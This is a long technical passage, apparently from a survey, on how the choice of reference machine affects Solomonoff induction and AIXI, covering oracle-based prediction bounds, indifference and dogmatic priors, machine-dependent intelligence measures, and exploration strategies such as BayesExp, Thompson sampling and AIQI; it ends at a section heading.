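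Averaging over machines with weights chosen in some other way does not help either, because choosing the weights is the same problem as choosing a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that an average of universal priors, with positive weight on every universal machine, is always the universal prior of some single machine, and that every universal prior is an average of this kind.

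Leike and Hutter discuss a weaker requirement, that a machine should have short translators to and from some reference machine. This would exclude Müller's machine with the million coin tosses, but not the grue machine, because a short program can describe 1,000 greens followed by blues. Leike and Hutter also point out that we would still have to choose the reference machine.

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This relies on facts about the world instead of a convention, but someone still has to decide which physical states stand for which messages, so Müller's objection seems to apply too.

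Solomonoff did not think the choice needed to be objective. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and that he considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of the theory. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) discusses subjectivity as one of the method's main properties, along with completeness, incomputability and diversity. On this view, a scientist should choose a machine on which ideas that have proved useful have short programs. Sterkenburg accepts that there may be good arguments for a particular machine, but says they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

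### Giving the machine what the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues develop a similar idea into a theorem. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which they measure by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves a piece of information. This length depends on what the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can get it by typing a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

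A learner's information vantage point consists of a universal machine U and an oracle q. The oracle is a second input tape, from which every program can read. It holds everything available to the learner before the data arrive, such as stored files, software and a copy of the web. The learner predicts with

M^q(x) = the probability that U, given q and a random program, prints something that begins with x.

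A program can now be short because it reads most of what it needs from q. If another programming language suits the learner better, q can include an interpreter for it, and using that language lengthens the program only by a pointer to the interpreter.

Now consider a rival predictor with the code p. Its algorithmic mutual information with the data x, relative to q, is

MI^q(p : x) = log [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)],

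where M^(p,q) is the predictor that can read both p and q. This is the number of bits by which access to p would reduce the learner's total log loss on x. Suppose x consists of 1,000 coin flips. If p contains a list of the results, the mutual information is close to 1,000 bits. If p contains 1,000 unrelated coin flips, it is close to zero, although the code is just as long.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for every sequence x,

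loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant,

where the constant depends only on U. The proof has two steps. A universal predictor that can read p is able to run the rival's code, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Giving that predictor access to q as well can increase its loss by no more than another constant. The rival's loss is therefore at least that of M^(p,q), minus a constant, and the difference between the losses of M^q and M^(p,q) is the mutual information.

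The dominance bound alone would set the limit at roughly the length of the shortest program that produces p from q. The new limit is never much larger and can be far smaller, because it counts only the information the code contains about the data. Thousands of lines of irrelevant code therefore give a rival no advantage.

### Can anyone design a better predictor?

A rival can beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such a rival. Suppose a program r reads q, uses as many random bits as it likes, and writes the code p of a new predictor. Then

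the average of MI^q(p : x) ≤ the length of r + a constant.

This is because M^q's random input contains r with a probability of about 2^(−length of r), and when it does, M^q can build the new predictor and use it. If r is 100 bits long, M^q therefore gives the data at least about 2^(−100) times the average probability it would give them with the new predictor's help.

A program could still succeed by luck, for example by printing 1,000 random guesses that happen to match the next 1,000 coin flips. But the proof also implies that the chance of exceeding the limit by 20 bits or more is below one in a million.

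To apply the theorem to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes, including human thought, are computable. An engineer is then also a program with access to q, so she cannot invent a predictor much better than M^q. She can improve the predictions by collecting new data or adding files that the machine lacked, but this changes the vantage point.

This also helps explain why the line f(x) = x seemed a better guess than the cubic in the earlier modulo-19 example. A short program can select the line after seeing only f(4) = 4. A program that selected the cubic that early would have to contain information equivalent to all three examples.

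### Limits of the guarantee

The bound compares M^q only with other accessible methods, so it still holds when none of them, including M^q, can predict the data. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure M^q will predict accurately. They also show that, when the data come from a computable random process, the complexity of that process relative to q limits the learner's excess loss compared with any predictor at all. But they consider this second bound weak, because a learner's information does not limit how complex the world may be.

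Goodman's riddle therefore remains unsolved, as it did for Schurz's meta-induction, on which Ebtekar and colleagues draw. "Always green" and "green for the first 1,000, then blue" are both short programs. Although M^q competes with every program, including those nobody has written, the theorem gives no reason to expect "always green" to be right.

The method also still depends on the machine. If the oracle contains finitely many bits, a designer can build them into the machine, and the method becomes ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. The proposal adds a reason for choosing that machine, which is that short programs on it can use the learner's own information. Two people who know different things should then use different machines, much as Solomonoff thought.

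The oracle's arrangement can introduce an inductive bias, just as its contents can. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, which in Jorge Luis Borges's story holds every possible 410-page book. It would be useless as an oracle, because directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book, unless the librarians had put *Hamlet* somewhere easy to describe, such as on an altar. Similarly, a designer who stored the grue rule at the shortest address would get something close to the grue machine.

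Background information can also either go in the oracle or be treated as earlier data. Rathmanner and Hutter suggested treating it as earlier data, because if we put all of our scientific knowledge in front of a short sequence, the whole string is long and the choice of machine should matter little. Suppose the background is a long run of 0s. If the run is treated as earlier data, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the run is in the oracle, that probability stays above some fixed positive number, however long the run is, because the learner now has to compete with predictors that start afresh on the new data. The oracle gives a separate guarantee for each new task, but the limits on loss add up over many tasks. To minimize total loss, Ebtekar and colleagues recommend treating everything as one long sequence.

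Finally, the bound holds only for log loss. Suppose instead that a learner must guess each bit outright and is scored by its number of errors. On a sequence built by Putnam's method, the learner gets all of the first 1,000 bits wrong, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500 errors. Both rules are so simple that they have close to zero mutual information with the data, so the bound fails by about 500 errors. Under log loss, a predictor can limit its loss by giving probabilities near 1/2, but a learner that must guess outright doesn't have this option. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires the incomputable predictions of M^q, and they hope to find a bound that takes this into account. An agent must also commit to a choice each time it acts, and for AIXI even the invariance theorem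 has no counterpart.

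## How can a bad prior keep AIXI from learning?

AIXI chooses actions using the universal prior of Solomonoff induction. For a predictor, a badly chosen reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss. AIXI has no such bound, because its actions affect which data it sees. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that make AIXI indifferent between all actions, or make it follow a foolish policy forever.

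### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the whole model fits on one line. For an agent that lives for m steps and has reached step k, the next action is

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{eₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−length of q)

A percept eₜ consists of the observation and the reward rₜ that follow the action aₜ. The braces show what each sum or maximum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

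- Σ{q} 2^(−length of q) adds up the weights of all programs q that turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into the percepts e₁ to eₘ on the reference machine. Each program is a possible environment, which reads one action at a time and prints a percept before it reads the next. Programs that do not reproduce the agent's actual past drop out of the sum, and in this way the formula applies Bayes' rule.
- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, or the discounted total if its life is unlimited.
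- Σ{eₘ} averages over the percepts that could follow the last action.
- max{aₘ} selects the best last action. It stands inside the sums over earlier percepts, so the agent can plan a different last action for each thing it might have seen by then.
- arg max{aₖ} returns the action that starts the best plan.

To get true expected rewards, we would have to divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the past. This total is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action AIXI chooses.

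AIXI has a reason to explore because its formula alternates maxima and sums. Suppose an agent has two levers. The steady lever always pays 0.5. The unknown lever either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent's prior gives probability p to its paying 1. If p is 1/2 and two steps remain, every plan that fixes both pulls in advance earns 1 on average. But an agent that tries the unknown lever and then picks the better one averages 1.25, because it earns 2 half the time and 0.5 otherwise. With n steps left, trying the unknown lever is worthwhile only if p is above 1/(n+1).

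Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the theory as parameter-free and AIXI as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". It also notes that the universal prior depends "(slightly)" on the choice of machine. Hutter was more cautious later, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), where AIXI is optimal only if the optimality theorems for induction and for decision theory still hold when the two are combined.

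### What the agent never sees

Suppose the agent with two levers lives for 99 steps and p is 0.005. Trying the unknown lever would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.01, so the agent pulls the steady lever. Doing so gives it no information about the unknown lever, so p stays at 0.005. The required probability rises as fewer steps remain, so the agent never tries the unknown lever. If that lever would have paid 1, the agent loses 0.5 at every step. A predictor with the same prior would learn what the unknown lever pays after watching somebody else pull it once.

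The agent's predictions are nevertheless perfect. It expects 0.5 at every step and receives 0.5. Leike proves a general result of this kind, known as on-policy value convergence. Let ξ be the agent's mixture, μ the true environment and π any policy. If the prior gives μ a positive weight, then, with probability 1,

(value of π in ξ) − (value of π in μ) → 0

as the agent follows π in μ.

The proof for sequence prediction also works here. With a fixed policy, the agent and its environment produce a single random sequence. The mixture dominates the true distribution of that sequence, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities, and its estimate of the policy's value converges to the true value. This holds for AIXI's own policy too.

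But the theorem covers only the policy that produces the data. Another policy may have a much higher value in μ but a low value in ξ. The agent then has no reason to follow it, so it may never discover its mistake. In the lever example, the mistake came from a low prior probability and a short life. Leike and Hutter show that some choices of reference machine can lead to much worse mistakes.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

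The indifference prior works by scrambling the agent's actions. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent lives for m steps. Leike and Hutter define a machine that reads the first m bits of its random input as a scrambling string and the rest as an ordinary program. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action only if the matching scrambling bit is 1, then passes the result to the program.

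If a program gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, the agent earns the reward by choosing 1 when the first scrambling bit is 0, and by choosing 0 when the bit is 1. The two cases are equally likely, so either choice has an expected reward of 1/2. The agent can infer the first bit from the first reward, but the second bit comes from a separate coin flip, so knowing the first doesn't help it choose the next action.

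The same reasoning applies to every program, because the actions that reach it are uniformly random whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward over the m steps, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. AIXI is then much like the uniform agent in sequence prediction. With more than two actions, the machine can number them and shift each one by a random amount, wrapping around at the end of the list.

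The scrambling machine is still universal, because a scrambling string of m zeros lets any program run normally. But it has no programs shorter than m bits, and it scrambles actions only for the lifetime it was built for. If the agent lives longer, its later actions reach the program unscrambled and matter again.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

The dogmatic prior can control an agent with an unlimited life. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π prescribes. After the first departure from π, it pays a reward of 0 for ever, which they call "hell". A program can run π to check each action, so ν belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. The new mixture is

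ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. As the previous section explained, a mixture of this kind is again universal.

If ε is 0.1, the environment that punishes disobedience has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture has a weight of 0.05. The remaining 0.45 is unassigned, which a semimeasure allows. When the two weights are normalized to sum to 1, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.91 to the punishing environment and 0.09 to the ordinary mixture.

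These probabilities do not change while the agent obeys. Both components assign the same probability as each other to each percept, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor. After a million obedient steps, the agent still gives punishment a probability of 0.91.

Let v be the value that the ordinary mixture assigns to continuing with π. The agent compares its options as follows:

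| Next action | Value if disobedience brings punishment (0.91) | Value under the ordinary mixture (0.09) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey π | v | v | v |
| Depart from π | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

If v is above 0.1, obeying is the only optimal action. The agent will depart from a policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it. If it does depart and receives any positive reward, it learns at once that it is not in hell.

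The two mixtures hardly differ as predictors. The new one gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/20 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is at most about 4 bits higher. It makes the same predictions as ξ at every step on the data that an obedient agent sees. Their predictions differ only for actions that the agent does not take, but this difference can make the agent lose nearly all the reward it could have had.

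Leike later gave a version of the construction that does not require the mixture itself to belong to the hypothesis class. He gives every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys π and becomes hell when it departs, and he moves 1 − ε of the original's weight to the twin. With ε at 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to being punished if it departs, so departing is worth at most 0.1. A dogmatic agent can still learn a great deal, because data shift its belief toward the pair of twins that fits the world it sees. But the proportions within each pair never change while the agent obeys π, since both twins predict the same observations.

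One participant in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, describes an AIXI whose prior makes it print "I am stupid" repeatedly. Its operators could try to stop this by withholding all reward. But if ε is small enough, they might never withhold it consistently enough, because a stray reward caused by something like a cosmic ray could keep the agent's expected reward above the threshold.

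### Which policies can AIXI follow?

If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a dogmatic prior under which only that policy is optimal. There are finitely many possible histories in that lifetime, and the expected reward under the ordinary mixture is positive after each one. We can therefore choose an ε below all of these values, so that the agent never has a reason to depart from the policy.

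Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with an unlimited lifetime can come as close as we like to the value of any computable policy, in every environment. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the total weight. A dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow the policy for 44 steps therefore keeps its value within 0.01 of the policy's.

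In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent predicts a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Suppose the sequence consists only of 1s, and a policy guesses 0, 0, 1 repeatedly, earning an average of 1/3. With a dogmatic prior for this policy and a small enough ε, AIXI follows it forever, although guessing by coin toss would earn an average of 1/2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI comes to predict that two of every three guesses will earn nothing, but it also predicts that any other guess would probably end all future reward.

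A similar prior can make AIXI play one slot machine forever, even if that machine pays 0.2 on average and another pays 0.9. In an environment with several states, AIXI can get stuck in any loop of actions that brings some expected reward.

### An intelligence test that depends on the machine

These results also affect a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define an agent's intelligence as its performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. In the form that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy π is

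Υ(π) = the sum over all environments ν of (weight of ν) × (value of π in ν).

A policy π's score on the test equals its value in the universal mixture. AIXI maximises that value by definition, so it gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states AIXI's optimality in this relative sense. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, although AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment.

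If the test and the agent use different machines, AIXI's score can be almost as low as possible. An agent that minimises expected reward under the test's prior gets the lowest score. That agent is not computable, but a computable policy can get as close to its score as we like by copying its actions for enough steps. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow this policy.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell, while any other first action brings a reward of 1 at every step. If this environment has a weight of 0.99 and an ordinary universal mixture has the remaining 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it a nearly maximal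 score.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out that we can pick any environment and choose a machine on which it almost completely determines an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that simple environments count too much even on an ordinary machine. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less.

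Legg and Hutter wrote that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", although they accepted that a different machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by limiting its number of states and symbols. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the choice of machine is a serious problem for weaker agents, but AIXI should score well on any machine if it can train before the test. With the dogmatic prior, however, training doesn't help if AIXI chooses its own actions, because it obeys the policy during training too and its belief in punishment stays the same.

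Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure skill at chess, for example, we could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is reasonable for a test with a stated purpose, but it means giving up the claim that one agent is the most intelligent in general.

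### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, whatever its universal prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is admissibility from Wald's theory, with environments as the possible states of the world.

Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose, to the contrary, that a rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Take the first such history and define a "buddy environment" for π as follows:

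1. It reproduces the observations and rewards of that history.
2. If the agent then takes the action that π prescribes, it pays 1 at every later step.
3. If the agent takes any other action, it pays 0 at every later step.

Both policies receive the same rewards until they separate. After that, π receives the full reward at every step and the rival receives none. If they separate at step 11 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the value of π is higher by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The rival therefore does worse than π in at least one environment, which contradicts the assumption.

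The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It is also simple enough to belong to much smaller hypothesis classes, so the result does not depend on unusual programs. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

In Wald's theory, discarding inadmissible procedures can narrow the choice. Here, Pareto optimality excludes nothing, because for every policy the hypothesis class contains an environment that favors it. An agent that always presses the same button is Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

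Hutter also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal. This means that if we subtract any other policy's value from AIXI's in each environment, weight the differences by the prior and add them up, the total is never negative. Leike shows that this is the same as having the highest Legg-Hutter score, so it depends on the machine in the same way. Hutter wrote in a 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike replies that, until somebody finds new arguments, AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

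### Are the bad machines unnatural?

Nobody would choose the scrambling machine or a dogmatic one by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that we should consider both unnatural. The previous section mentioned the idea of requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter calculate upper limits for the translators in both directions:

| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on U | Bits needed to run U on the bad machine |
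|---|---|---|
| Indifference, for lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and the other K terms are the complexities of the lifetime, the policy and the number ε.

A limit on translator length is effective against the indifference prior because, for a lifetime of a million steps, every program on the scrambling machine must begin with a million scrambling bits. The limit also excludes dogmatic priors for policies that take a long program to describe.

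But it does not exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies. The translator from U to the dogmatic machine needs only 4 bits when ε is 0.1, and 20 bits when ε is one in a million. A policy such as "always do nothing" adds very little to the translator in the other direction.

Differences this small hardly matter in prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on one reference machine, chosen to keep the constants in their theorems small, and that its details would then matter little. This is sensible for a predictor, but an agent may still fail to learn even if the translator between two machines is only a few bits long, because a few bits are enough to make a threat more probable than everything else.

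In reply to Leike and Hutter's question about what else we should want from a machine, Alexander and Hutter propose symmetry. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, and give every environment a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. We can make an ordinary machine symmetric by adding a first bit to every program that determines whether the rewards are reversed. On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards has an intelligence of 0, and an agent changed to treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards gets the negative of its original score.

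Symmetry removes a bias between reward and punishment, but it does not prevent dogmatic priors. Suppose a prior gives a weight of 0.45 to an environment where each obedient action earns a reward of 0.5 and disobeying once brings −1 at every step from then on. Symmetry requires the same weight for the mirror image, where obedience earns −0.5 and disobeying once brings 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent starts by obeying, because one obedient action rules out one of the two environments, while disobeying might be impossible to undo. If the agent receives 0.5, it rules out the mirror image. It then gives the first environment a probability of at least 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, for as long as obedience earns 0.5.

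Several participants in the LessWrong discussion expected a prior based on an ordinary programming language such as C++ to avoid the problem, but they had no proof. Leike and Hutter's theorems do not contradict that expectation, because they show only that some universal priors are bad. That is enough to refute the claim that universality alone makes an agent behave well. Even an ordinary language would leave a weaker form of the problem, since Laurent Orseau has proved that under every universal prior there is a computable environment in which AIXI's value never approaches the best attainable value.

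### Where the threat fails

Some agents escape the dogmatic prior because they care only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is always one step. In the earlier example, the policy guesses 0, 0, 1 when every bit is 1. Once the agent has learned that a guess of 0 will earn nothing, obeying the policy when it calls for a 0 is worth almost nothing. Even a small chance of earning a reward makes 1 the better guess, because losing all later rewards does not matter to this agent.

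We can also limit the number of errors. Suppose for simplicity that all hypotheses are deterministic and that the true one has weight w. At each step, the agent adds up the weights of the hypotheses that predict a reward for each guess, and picks the guess with the highest total. The true hypothesis predicts a reward for the correct guess, so the highest total is at least w. If the chosen guess is wrong, the agent rules out all the hypotheses that predicted a reward for it. The weights of all hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the agent can make at most 1/w errors.

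For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, the agent's limit is 1,024 errors, while a predictor's is 10. The agent's limit is higher because its hypotheses may contain a separate prediction for each possible guess, and the agent tests only the prediction for the guess it makes. A dogmatic prior with ε at 0.1 can reduce the true hypothesis's weight to a twentieth of its original value, which raises the agent's limit to 20,480 errors but keeps it finite.

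Other agents avoid this problem because their hypothesis class contains no hell. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Such a process is ergodic if every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if its class contains only ergodic processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon keeps growing. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. As it grows, a fixed period of exploration uses up a smaller share of the remaining discounted reward.

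Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class if the agent's horizon does not grow. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, for example, a 100-step punishment is almost as bad as a permanent one, because everything after it carries less than 0.003% of the total weight. The class also excludes every world in which an agent can do itself permanent harm, whereas AIXI's class includes all such worlds that are computable.

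## Can exploration or guidance correct a bad prior?

A Bayesian agent can keep a mistaken belief forever because it never takes the action that would refute it. One remedy is more exploration. Some agents designed to explore more approach the best attainable value in every computable environment, even from a badly chosen prior, but they also tend to enter any trap they can reach. Safer methods each replace a good prior with some other assumption about the world or about a teacher.

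### What counts as success

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment, and Leike adds a third. All of them use the gap between the best value attainable from the agent's present history and the value of the agent's own policy from there. In every environment of the class:

- a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has a gap that approaches zero with probability 1;
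- a weakly asymptotically optimal agent has an average gap, over all steps so far, that approaches zero with probability 1;
- an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has an expected gap that approaches zero.

Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in a million steps, so the average gap between its reward and the best possible approaches zero, and it is weakly optimal. But if each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the gap is at least 0.1 at every mistake. Since the mistakes never end, the gap does not approach zero, and the agent is not strongly optimal.

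These standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent that has trapped itself in a "hell" without rewards therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

A policy is self-optimising relative to another policy if its gap approaches zero on the histories that the other policy produces. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy has this property for a class of environments, the Bayesian agent for that class has it too. Leike notes that this theorem has caused much confusion because its usual statement does not make clear which policy produces the histories. The theorem shows that AIXI can learn from the histories of a sufficiently thorough explorer, but it does not show that AIXI will explore thoroughly itself.

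### Why AIXI stops exploring too early

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always yields a reward of 0.5. A risky action yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always yielding 0, 1/4 to it yielding 1 from the start, and smaller probabilities to each later step at which the reward could become 1.

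At the first step, the agent can try the risky action once and go back to the safe one if it fails. This plan is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, so it beats playing safe. If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

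Laurent Orseau proved that every Bayesian agent has this weakness if its class contains all computable environments. Leike gives a proof along these lines:

1. Consider an environment in which waiting pays 0.5 and exploring is very expensive. An agent that explores at step t gets no reward until all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight has passed. It then returns to where it started.
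2. Suppose the agent explores infinitely often. Each time it does so, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's own estimate of this value must shrink towards zero too.
3. But the estimate cannot do this. The prior gives the environment some weight w, and the data never lower it, because the environment predicts them with certainty. In the agent's mixture, waiting for ever is therefore always worth at least w/2, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value in that mixture.
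4. So the agent explores for the last time at some step t₀. Another computable environment is identical up to t₀, but exploring after that pays 1 at every step. The agent never finds out, and loses 0.5 for ever.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect", and it arises under every positive prior.

### Limits on every exploration strategy

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better. They proved that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. Leike stresses that the result also requires that the policy not choose its actions at random.

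In this example, the discount factor is 0.9. In environment A, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. Playing down three times in a row loses about 0.14 in value, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. Environment B is identical until the agent plays down three times in a row after step T, and from then on every down gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never plays down three times in a row after step T. Its value in B after step T is therefore at most 0.5, although playing down from then on would be worth about 0.73.

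Random exploration can solve this problem. Suppose an agent in environment A chooses down with probability 1/∛t at step t. This probability falls to zero, so the agent's value approaches 0.5. But a run of three downs starting at step t has a probability of about 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent keeps making such runs for ever. In environment B it would therefore discover the reward.

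Lattimore and Hutter prove two more limits for deterministic agents. No computable agent is even weakly optimal, for much the same reason that no computable predictor is universal. An environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 only for an action the agent does not choose. Under some far-sighted discounting, no agent is weakly optimal, computable or not. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps. To test a plan properly, the agent must therefore follow it for about as many steps as it has already taken. If it keeps doing this, its average gap cannot approach zero.

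### Agents that explore enough

For a constant discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of random actions lasting about log t steps. On average, it spends about 100 of its first million steps exploring. But if its current model keeps leading it to do worse than the best plan would, some burst will almost surely follow the best plan for long enough to refute the model.

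Random bursts of exploration don't depend on what the agent already knows. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, explores only when it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. If the best plan for learning has an information gain above a threshold, BayesExp follows it for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls towards zero over time, but bursts still become rare, because an agent whose prior contains 100 bits of uncertainty can expect at most 100 bursts that each have an information gain of one bit or more.

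Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why the agent should not simply seek surprising observations. Such an agent would watch a tile showing random noise forever, because noise stays unpredictable even when there is nothing left to learn about it.

In Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, then draws again. If the rewards are lower than the sampled environment predicts, that environment becomes less probable. If the sampled environment predicts rewards that are too low, the agent may learn nothing from that draw. But the true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent continues to draw it, or others like it, and finds the better rewards. In 2016, Leike,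 Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that Thompson sampling makes the agent optimal in mean.

BayesExp and Thompson sampling can both free an agent from a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that departing from some policy will end all reward. Departing once would give it about 0.47 bits of information in expectation, so BayesExp will try it when its threshold is low enough. Thompson sampling draws an environment without this penalty about one time in ten, and the agent then acts as if the penalty did not exist.

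Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it acts on each sampled environment for too long. In an example from Leike, exploring takes two steps, and the agent always completes both even though it would do better to turn back after one. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) overcomes this problem with the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. The more information Inq expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

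### Predicting returns instead of the world

All of these agents model their environment. Many practical reinforcement-learning programs are model-free, meaning they learn directly how much reward each action tends to bring. Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It is the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically optimal, up to a small error, in general environments.

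For each possible action, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. AIQI learns the true return only H steps later, so it runs several predictors side by side, each recording returns only at widely spaced steps. As the predictions improve, the agent chooses better actions, and the predictions come to reflect those choices.

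With a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can get within 0.1 of the best value by choosing one action in 1,000 at random and using 104 predictors to predict returns over 66 steps, rounded down to thousandths. The gap does not shrink to zero because AIQI never stops exploring.

The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the predictors must give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on what AIQI does, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it.

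The agents' guarantees compare as follows:

| Agent | Type of optimality | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | weak | deterministic environments, constant discount factor |
| BayesExp | weak | effective horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | no condition on the discount weights |
| Inq | strong | bounded effective horizon |
| AIQI | strong, up to a chosen error | grain of truth, bounded effective horizon |

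None of them specifies how long the agent will take. Leike considers a class of slot machines with 101 arms. The first arm always pays slightly less than 1, say 0.99, one unknown arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent keeps pulling the first arm and loses 1 unit of reward in 100 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the perfect arm and loses about 50.

### Tests in small mazes

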